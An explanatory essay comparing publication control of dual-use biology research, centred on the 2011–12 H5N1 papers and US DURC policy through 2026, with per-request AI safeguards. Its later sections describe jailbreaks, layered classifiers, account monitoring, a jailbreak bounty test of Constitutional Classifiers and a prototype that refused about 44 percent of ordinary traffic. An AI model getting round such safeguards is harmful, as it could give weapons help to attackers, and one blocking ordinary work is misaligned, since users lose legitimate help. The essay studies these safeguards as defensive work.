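# Publication control and AI-generated answers: where the comparison holds and where it fails

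## How a dangerous paper and a dangerous AI answer are controlled

Publication control means deciding whether to publish a scientific finding in full, in part, only to selected readers or not at all. Since the early 2000s, governments, journals and laboratories have used it for a small number of life-science findings that could be used to cause harm. Companies that run large AI models now have a related worry, because people can ask the models directly for dangerous technical help. These companies use per-request control, in which automatic safeguards decide whether the model answers each request, refuses it or passes it to a weaker model. People who work on the problem disagree about how much of what has been learned from publication control applies to per-request control.

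### Dual-use research of concern

In arms control, "dual use" describes civilian technology that can also serve military ends. The phrase entered biology policy largely through the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Congress had asked for advice after somebody mailed anthrax spores to several public figures in October 2001. The dilemma, as the committee described it, is that biologists often develop vaccines and drugs with the same techniques that a hostile government or group would use to make a weapon.

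The committee proposed that the biosafety committees already in place at some 400 American institutions review research, and that a national board advise on hard cases. It did not think biology could copy the controls on nuclear material, because well over 10,000 life-science journals were in print, the methods of genetic engineering were on the internet, and the equipment was for sale around the world. It also did not believe that anyone could draw the line between proper and improper research in advance and in general terms. The national board, called the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), began work in 2005 under the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

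The board soon saw that much of biology would count as dual use, so it marked out a smaller class, dual-use research of concern (DURC). NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) defines DURC as research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows the class most, because nearly any advance in microbiology might help a weapon-maker after years of further work, while DURC covers only results that someone could misuse more or less as they stand. The definition also requires reviewers to guess how others would use a result.

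To help reviewers find such work, the Fink committee named seven "experiments of concern", which, according to the National Research Council's summary, included making an infectious agent more lethal and making vaccines useless. The NSABB later drew up seven similar categories, covering research that would do any of the following: make an agent more harmful, defeat immunity or vaccines, help an agent resist treatment or escape detection, help it spread, change the hosts it can infect, make a host population more susceptible, or create a new agent or bring back an extinct one. A study that falls into one of these categories gets a closer look but is not banned for that reason. The board has consistently held that scientists should go ahead with most DURC and can publish it responsibly.

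### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In September 2005 the board reviewed its first manuscripts, two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and readily advised the journals to publish both openly. It faced a harder case six years later.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and very rarely passes between them, but by 2011 it had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Until then, nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread among mammals. The NIH paid two teams to study this, one under Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each team produced a modified virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier sent a manuscript to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

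The fullest account of what followed is Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which first ran in *Nature* in May 2012. On 12 October 2011, couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight members of the NSABB, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with some two dozen advisers and non-voting members. They argued for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of e-mails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of cutting a paper, which he thought was a slippery slope, but he changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

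On 21 November the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody replicate the experiments. It also recommended that the authors explain the purpose of the research and the safety measures around it. The NIH made this advice public on 20 December. The government passed it to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation and promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

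Board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints with the other official statements. They had unanimously advised against full publication because they judged the possible harm to be unusually large and to outweigh the benefit. They knew that nobody had given such advice in the life sciences before. They still wanted the basic result published, because governments could not prepare for a natural pandemic of this kind without knowing that it was possible, so they recommended removing only the details that would help someone repeat the experiments.

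The editors of both journals would consider shortened papers only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories around the world could still get the full data, but no system existed for sharing it with them. On 20 January, leading researchers in the field, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in the most contentious experiments to allow time for discussion.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then called 22 people to Geneva for 16 and 17 February, including both lead researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they compared the full and shortened versions of the papers. Some of them pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could fairly easily work out what the editors had removed. Somebody would also have to decide who could see the details, which body would govern access, and how laboratories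 in many countries would keep the details secret. The participants agreed that redaction was not workable for these two papers, given how urgently health authorities needed the data, but they thought the world might need a system of restricted access in future.

Most of the group preferred full publication, after a delay for public explanation and a review of laboratory safety. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies, did not support this, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), a report by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service.

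The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised manuscripts in silence for two hours, then heard from the authors, and by some accounts questioned Fouchier for another two hours. They also saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field and received a classified security briefing. An important clarification was that the modified viruses were less reliably lethal to ferrets than many readers of the first drafts had supposed. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that export-control rules and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none.

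The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, subject to scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives each side's reasoning. The majority now held that the data would not enable misuse in the near term, that they could improve surveillance for dangerous strains, and that the United States would lose other countries' cooperation if it was seen to censor health information. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately. They also doubted its benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory and existing surveillance could not detect a new strain in real time.

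It is hard to say how much the board was swayed by new evidence and how much by the loss of the middle option. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper, said that no new data had lessened the concern about either the spread or the virulence of the virus. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, complained in a letter that the presentations had been one-sided; the NIH official who ran the board disagreed. Scientific American reports that Keim and several colleagues still said afterwards that publication with controlled access would have been best. A vote for full publication in March therefore did not always mean that the member thought November's advice had been wrong.

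The US government accepted the advice on 20 April. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send the final paper to *Science*. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that he had it. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* printed Fouchier's on 22 June in a special issue. The issue's introduction, excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Science* (2012), describes more than eight months of public controversy.

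### What the decision took for granted

The whole procedure depended on a fixed text. Board members could read every line of a manuscript, argue about particular passages and mark the ones to cut. The authors revised between November and March, but each vote concerned one version that every member had read. The board could even specify that no further information be included that would let a reader build a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air among mammals.

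It also depended on knowing who the authors were. Fouchier and Kawaoka had employers and a funder, and they could travel to Geneva and Bethesda, answer questions, rewrite sections and agree to stop work for a while. Only eighteen people voted in March. They had just two papers to judge and weeks to prepare, but they still split. NSABB later concluded that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

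Finally, publication was the single moment that mattered, because no option remained afterwards. Board members heard Osterholm say more than once, "You can't unring a bell." The moment was a little less clear in practice, because Fouchier had already described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. But only a few people had the detailed data, and the board treated publication as the irreversible step.

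In November 2012 the board listed four attributes that should make a future H5N1 paper a candidate for special handling. The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm; the harm could come soon; countermeasures are missing or weak; and misuse would take little further information and only skills and materials that are easy to get. A paper need not have all four, and one might be serious enough to qualify it alone. Special handling could mean changing a paper's content, timing or distribution. Each of these judgments is about a particular piece of research. Meanwhile, US policy had begun to move the review to before a manuscript existed.

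### How a model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

When a request comes in, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates a fresh set of probabilities for the next place, given the request and the token just added, and so on until the answer ends. Suppose that somebody asks how to keep bread fresh. The likeliest opening might be "Store" at 40 percent, with "Keep" at 30 percent and many others behind them, and whichever word the draw produces shifts the odds for every word after it. The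 probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(answer | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens in order. Because the factors multiply, any exact wording of a long answer is usually very improbable, even if the substance is nearly certain. If only two tokens were plausible at each of 100 steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible answers, many of which would give the same advice in different words.

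Engineers can turn the randomness down so that the software always picks the most likely token. This should give the same answer every time, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that commercial services still vary at this setting. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, explains that the variation comes from rounding. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many users' requests the machine is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one is picked, and the answers diverge from that point.

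Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a vendor of code-editing software, cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. It also reports that the outputs all matched once engineers rewrote the calculation to keep the order constant, which added about a third in overhead. So a developer who accepts the overhead can make a model repeatable, but only for identical requests. If the user changes a word, or asks the same thing later in a longer conversation, the input is different and the model may well produce a different text.

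An editor can hold back a finished manuscript, but an AI answer does not exist until somebody asks for it. Although a model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in its training material, most of what it has learned is spread over its parameters, where no one can look up the answer to a given question. A developer therefore has to act on the request, on the model's tendencies, or on the text as it forms.

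### The safeguards on an answer

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it further, with examples and feedback, until it tends to decline certain kinds of request. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer. The training makes refusals to those requests very likely but doesn't guarantee them.

A classifier is a separate automatic filter that reads the request, the answer or the model's internal activity, and can block the exchange if it detects forbidden content. It typically gives a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. A stricter setting stops more dangerous exchanges, but also more harmless or legitimate ones. Blocking one of these is called a false refusal.

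A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Researchers have found jailbreaks for many models, and developers change their safeguards in response.

A developer can keep more of these safeguards in place when it hosts the model itself. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can put classifiers before and after the model, watch for patterns of misuse, replace the model or close an account. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. The download includes the model's refusal training but not the developer's filters, and whoever holds the weights can alter the model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarizes the outside experts' assessment in the *International AI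 Safety Report 2026*, notes that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limits, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

On a hosted model with all these parts in place, one classifier may screen a request before it reaches the model, the model may then refuse it, and another classifier may check any answer as it is generated. This takes seconds, and usually no person reads the exchange before the user gets the answer. The developer's staff make their decisions earlier, when they choose what to train the model against and where to set the filters.

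| | A paper under publication control | An AI answer under per-request control |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One finished manuscript | A new text for each request |
| Moment | Before publication, over weeks or months | At every request, within seconds |
| Judge | Authors, editors, expert advisers and officials | The model's refusal training and automatic classifiers, under rules that the developer sets |
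| Audience | Every reader of the journal, or selected readers | The person who asked |
| Reversibility | None after publication | None for an answer already delivered; the developer of a hosted model can change how it handles the next request, but cannot recall open weights |

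## The case for extending research oversight to AI

When the NSABB first read the bird flu manuscripts, the viruses already existed, and the board could only decide how much to publish about them. US officials have since tried to make that decision earlier, while a funder can still reject an experiment or a scientist can redesign it. The best case for applying biology's approach to AI rests on this wider system of research oversight, in which journals play a small part. Its supporters want somebody to examine an AI model while engineers are still planning, training and testing it, because a model's refusal to answer, like an editor's decision, comes after the dangerous capability exists.

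### Treating language-model research as DURC

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) makes the proposal most directly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, want research on powerful generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to count as DURC. They see nothing in the definition that limits it to biology, since a computer laboratory can also produce knowledge or technology that others could use against public health or national security.

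Nearly every tool has harmful uses, so they need some way to keep the label off kitchen knives. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. To the objection that pathogens occur in nature while people make software, they reply that the modified H5N1 viruses had not existed in nature either. They also think biology is a closer parallel than nuclear technology. Nuclear work takes rare, closely monitored materials and usually a government, whereas by 2023 small groups could cheaply copy a capable language model. (This was truer of modest models than of the leading ones, which took a large company's money to train.)

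The proposal centres on a table that restates the NSABB's seven categories for language models. One category covers experiments that disrupt immunity or weaken a vaccine. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare immunity to a society's checks on false or harmful content, such as fact-checking software, content moderation and watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark a text as machine-made. Language models improved faster than these checks did, so more false content gets through. The models can also introduce hard-to-spot errors into computer code, legal documents or medical statements. The comparison holds fairly well, because the worry in both fields is that something new will get past defences people already rely on.

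Another category covers changes to an agent's host range, meaning the kinds of organism it can infect. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt this category to AI by arguing that because language models are cheap to copy and run, more people can use them for attacks such as fraudulent messages tailored to each victim. Their version concerns who can become an attacker rather than which victims an agent can reach. That may well be the more important question for AI, but biologists' experience of judging host range doesn't help much in answering it.

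The restated categories are also far broader. The NSABB wrote the originals to pick out a few projects from a huge field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis find that language models fit all seven and conclude that powerful generative AI research in general qualifies. If every project qualifies, reviewers can't use the label to decide which to examine first.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower version that largely avoids this problem. They focus on models trained on biological data or able to work with a lot of it. They want developers to test these models before release, starting with any capability that could contribute to a pandemic, and to restrict or modify only the most worrying ones. They argue that attempts to hold back scientific information run into practical and legal trouble, so reviewers should use "a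 scalpel rather than an ax".

Pannu and colleagues also draw a lesson from the history of rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC). Many older rules relied on lists of named pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, but they go out of date and can make people feel safer than they are, and expert panels have criticised them for more than a decade. Pannu and colleagues therefore want tests of what a model can do, whichever organism is involved. AI developers can use this lesson even though a model is not a virus. But the approach depends on good tests, and when the paper was written, no outside body had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

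### What the reviewers would examine

Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend standard tests of how easily people could deliberately abuse a model. They also want independent "red teams", testers who try to make a system misbehave, to look for unintended harm. Developers would publish the results alongside the model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis further recommend checking the training data and using better data, watermarking the output, and agreeing on how developers, users and others share responsibility. They consider some filtering of output useful, but warn that overpolicing language produces bland text and that people who talk to chatbots may start to write the same way.

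Review here covers the research project, the data and the model. Individual answers come up mainly in the argument that the developer should not carry all the blame for them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis discuss a 2022 European Commission proposal that, as they read it, would have made a manufacturer responsible for every output of a language model, even those the manufacturer could not have intended. They would rather spread responsibility among everyone who builds, adapts or uses the model, and they compare the developer's share to parents' limited responsibility for their children.

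A developer could therefore follow all of these recommendations and still have no rule for deciding which requests a released model should answer. Tests before release can show how the model responds to the kinds of request the testers thought of, and the results can lead the developer to remove a capability or withhold the model.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also see political value in the DURC label itself. They think that applying it to language-model research would show that governments take the research's effects on society seriously, and would give scientists and politicians a shared framework for their disputes. They don't want to ban the research, and they point out that gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, has continued under DURC rules. They don't insist on new law either, since voluntary commitments or an industry body might be enough, though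 they are unsure whether companies that have to promote their products can regulate themselves. It is hard to say how much such a symbol would matter, but the US rules show what the label has led to in biology.

### Review from the grant proposal onward

The US government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, the month of the NSABB's second vote on the bird flu papers. It required federal funding agencies to look for DURC among the projects they funded or were considering funding. A second policy, issued in September 2014 and in effect a year later, required institutions and their scientists to identify such work and manage its risks. In 2017, a further framework set out how government departments should review proposals that might create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are pathogens made more transmissible or more harmful. The government then lifted a freeze on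 federal funding for some gain-of-function studies.

The United States Government (2024) then merged these rules into a single policy. It put DURC in one category and the pandemic pathogens in a second category with stricter review. For both, the scientist and the institution had to identify covered work at the proposal stage, weigh its risks and benefits, and draft a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency would review this before deciding whether to fund the work.

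For the pandemic category, the reviewers had to come from outside the part of the agency that might fund the work. They could approve a project only if its benefits justified its risks and no safer method would answer the same question equally well. They also had to expect the scientists to communicate the results responsibly, so they considered publication before anyone did the experiment. An institution could ask the agency for advice if it thought the only workable precaution was not to do the research, or not to tell others about it.

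Review was also supposed to continue after the grant, because experiments produce unexpected results. The policy's stated aim was oversight "throughout the research lifecycle". Under such a system, a dangerous manuscript should rarely surprise an editor, since the institution and the funder should already have considered the research several times.

The 2024 policy came closest to the extension that Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted, but only in its voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to oversee research that could produce computational models, including AI, that directly enable the design of a new biological agent or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The institution would consider whether the research should go ahead and, if so, how to share the model and its data. This guidance applied regardless of who funded the work. It covered people who build models and did not address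 the later use of a general chatbot.

### The rules in late 2026

The 2024 policy, for which institutions had already prepared, was due to start on 6 May 2025 but never took full effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which directed officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. On 7 May, the NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

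The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its list of seven outcomes closely follows the NSABB's categories, but research that seeks or achieves one of them, or carries a substantial risk of doing so, can no longer receive federal money if it could have serious consequences for society. The older system required extra care and a plan for most DURC. Anyone who wants to extend US research oversight to AI now has to specify whether they mean the older system or the 2026 policy.

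If it is unclear whether a project falls under the ban, a single independent body reviews it and advises the funding agency. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals are covered, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal is not covered. If ongoing work may have come under the ban, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

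This is the policy in force in late 2026, although much of it was to be implemented in stages. Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has flagged stay paused until its own requirements and the review body are in place.

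The 2026 policy is more permissive about computational work than a supporter of extending oversight to AI would like. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. In 2024 the government had at least encouraged institutions to review some computational models before anyone shared them. The White House science office will set up a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

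Journals also have little to do under the policy, whose binding duties fall on scientists, institutions and funders. Editors "could consider" a stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks.

### Vague criteria, disputed benefits and public money

DURC guidance based on the NSABB's advice told scientists to think about harms that were "realistic" or "plausible", as well as some that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen kinds of damage. Biologists could do little with such language, though it may suit a regulator or a court. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the recommendations had no lasting effect on science, and they think this language is one reason why.

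The United States has had trouble fixing this. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page by the federal agency for health emergencies, presents the 2026 policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. But the policy defines "potential" as an outcome that experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood, and experts will disagree about which outcomes qualify. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to a Chinese-language report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The same report says that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned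 tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Vague criteria would probably cause more trouble in AI than in biology. A biologist can at least describe an experiment and ask colleagues what might come of it, whereas the developer of a general model would have to ask what millions of people might do with it.

The benefits are no easier to judge. Scientists still argue about whether gain-of-function research has produced much of practical value. For language models, Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite an analysis that lists 21 types of harm, while the benefits are hard to quantify, partly because developers don't build the models for any particular purpose. This is less of a problem for the narrower scheme of Pannu and colleagues, since a reviewer can ask what one biological capability is good for and who needs it. Strict rules could also stop researchers from posting models online, and small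 teams may be unable to afford the paperwork.

The hardest limit to get around is that US research oversight depends on federal funding. It works mainly because scientists want federal grants and will accept conditions to get them. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from the rules on possessing and transferring certain listed agents. The 2026 policy reaches somewhat further, because an institution that takes federal life-science money must also report relevant work that others pay for. It only strongly encourages laboratories with no federal funding to comply, and warns them about future eligibility. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all such research. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit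 security organisation, finds the same gap in the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that this leaves the DURC approach with little force against large AI developers, most of which are privately funded and do not need grants that an agency could withhold. But the problem lies in the American enforcement method, and early review does not depend on it. The European Union's AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models, whoever funds them. A 2023 US order similarly required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

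### How well the publication step works for papers

The journal is supposed to be the last check for anything earlier reviews miss, but many biologists now post their manuscripts on a preprint server before a journal accepts them. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, screens submissions quickly and in less depth than a journal would.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for signs of dual-use content in 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for terms from the 2024 US policy and an international export-control list, which left 2,361 papers. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average on any criterion reached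 3.

The researchers flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 met the threshold on a DURC criterion and 142 on a criterion for pandemic pathogens, with 56 meeting both. Fifty-three, including some already flagged on other grounds, met criteria the researchers devised themselves to catch sensitive practical detail. As a check, they scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had not selected. These averaged 0.02, compared with 1.16 for the selected papers, so the model was at least separating relevant biology from the rest.

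The 23 percent figure applies only to papers that the keyword search had already picked out. If the same share held for all 2,361 of those papers, about 550 would qualify, or roughly 1 percent of the whole collection. The scoring was also inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement among the three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and only eight reached 0.67, the minimum for tentative ones. No large panel of human experts checked the results.

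An abstract also contains the part of a study that the NSABB wanted to keep public in the bird flu case, so a high score doesn't mean that anybody published something they should have withheld. The data can't show whether an institution or funder had already reviewed and approved the project. The study does show that work of the kind the rules single out regularly appears on a server where nobody examines it closely first. A journal that later decides to withhold some details may find that they have been online for months. This supports the case for earlier review and should make AI developers wary of assuming that publication control works well for papers.

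Sharma and colleagues suggest modest changes. Preprint servers could let authors declare dual-use content, and applicants for grants to fund high-risk work could include a short self-assessment. Journals could keep abstracts open while giving detailed methods only to researchers whose identity they have checked.

One prominent paper already has an arrangement close to this last idea. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. The article is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, who worked on the paper, explains the arrangement. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and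 intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether their purpose is legitimate. The material is divided into tiers by how hazardous it is. Before receiving anything, approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy.

This tiered access is the middle option that the NSABB wanted for the bird flu papers but could not get. Microsoft believes it is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. The authors worked on the project confidentially for about two years, which gave them time to arrange it, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep it running. The authors also planned for the material to be released if the risk declines, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Few authors have that much time and money, but a shared service could spread the cost.

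Microsoft offers the IBBIS arrangement as a model for DURC in other fields. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to the tools themselves, with access depending on the tool's risk and on checks of the user's legitimacy. However, the IBBIS committee can inspect files before handing them over, while whoever grants access to an AI tool has to approve the user without knowing everything the tool will produce.

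## The case for supervising answers as a continuing service

The IBBIS committee has to judge a researcher before it hands over the files, because it has little control over them afterwards. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers keeps much more control. It can treat customers differently and quickly change a filter that fails. Many developers, and the scholars who write about "structured access", think this difference matters more than any resemblance to publishing. They regard a hosted model as a service that the developer can control for as long as it runs.

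### Lending the tool and keeping the model

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the idea its name. AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and methods a laboratory should release. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, thought they were starting from the wrong question. A trained model is a file that people can copy and inspect, but it is also a tool when run on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

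Partial disclosure works for medical records, where a hospital can release one fact and keep another private. It works badly for practical instructions, because the same instructions can be used for good or harm. Readers know either too little to use them or enough to use them for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the full model. The experts who met in Geneva in 2012 had faced much the same problem with the shortened H5N1 bird flu papers. Published information also spreads from reader to reader.

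With a hosted model, the developer can decide who uses it and for what, check whether they follow the rules, cap the number of requests and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. These controls only hold if the developer also keeps the weights and training code private. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The company sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those its staff judged case by case. Some biology laboratories already worked in a similar way, screening orders for DNA and making it for customers while keeping the machine themselves.

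At the time, OpenAI also wanted to stop outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but in November 2022 it released one of its own, ChatGPT. A developer that can change its rules at any moment can loosen them as easily as tighten them.

Critics object that structured access gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments could set the terms of access, as they do for shops that sell alcohol, though this depends on governments stepping in. Shevlane also argued that open release wouldn't share out the power that matters, because it lets each person use the model but gives nobody a say in how others use it.

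In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extend the idea to "AI scientists", systems that form hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out research with little human help. They cite the H5N1 dispute as a precedent for restricting publication but think automation makes the problem harder, because such a system could quickly produce more dangerous knowledge than anyone could contain. For sensitive research, they would let people and other AI agents reach the system only through a monitored online connection. The operator would admit trusted universities and government bodies, verify identities and audit the interactions. At any sign of dangerous intent, the operator would immediately cut off access and trace the request to the people and institutions responsible.

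Tomašev and colleagues would enforce this through computing power, since a large computing cluster is harder to acquire than algorithms and data are to copy. Their proposal is untested, and they concede that restricting access concentrates power and that wider access might help scientists find countermeasures sooner.

### What happens to a request

Developers have already built much of this for general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one working arrangement in detail. The company introduced it with its Claude Opus 4 model to prevent people with basic scientific training from getting serious help with weapons.

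When a classifier flags an exchange that refusal training has not stopped, the developer can block it or hand it to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and when its classifiers flagged a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to Anthropic's technical report on the model. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to flag some harmless requests too. It calls this a "safety margin" and can widen or narrow it.

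If the answer gets through the live filters, offline monitors review the conversation later, as far as privacy and data-retention rules allow. This is too late to stop the answer, but because no user is waiting, the developer can use more powerful and accurate software. Staff can use the results to see how often the live filters miss something and how often they wrongly block people.

The developer can also look for patterns across an account. One odd question may mean nothing, but a user who sets off the filters thirty times in a week probably warrants review. OpenAI is more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk, and says that for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, it improved how the safeguards handle context from several conversations. If the misuse is plain, the developer can close the account. A determined person may open another, so closure works best where the developer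 has checked who its users are. These checks can also allow the developer to relax restrictions for some users. Anthropic, for example, exempts some vetted organisations from certain blocks while continuing to monitor them.

Anthropic also pays researchers who report serious jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for others. When one turns up, staff use a language model to generate many similar examples and train the classifier on them, aiming for a fix within days or weeks. This is the main way the service improves with experience.

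Each layer compensates for failures in the others. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but other layers would still have to catch about one request in twelve.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Much of the detailed evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content a filter should allow, such as an explanation of high-school chemistry, and the kinds it should block. A language model then wrote many requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and rephrased these for variety, added ordinary harmless material, and trained two classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules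 and generate new examples.

One classifier reads the request. The other follows the answer as the model writes it and estimates, at every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

P(complete answer harmful | t₁, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens generated so far. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. The classifier has to judge unfinished text because the user is already reading the beginning.

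The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. Someone without expertise who was trying to make a weapon would need correct help with many steps and could not tell a good answer from a bad one, so a trick that worked on one question in five would not help them much.

To test a prototype, Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automatic grader found that it contained at least half the relevant detail an unguarded model typically gave. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained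 answers that met this standard for all ten questions. Under a stricter rule that required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, a rate no company could accept in a product.

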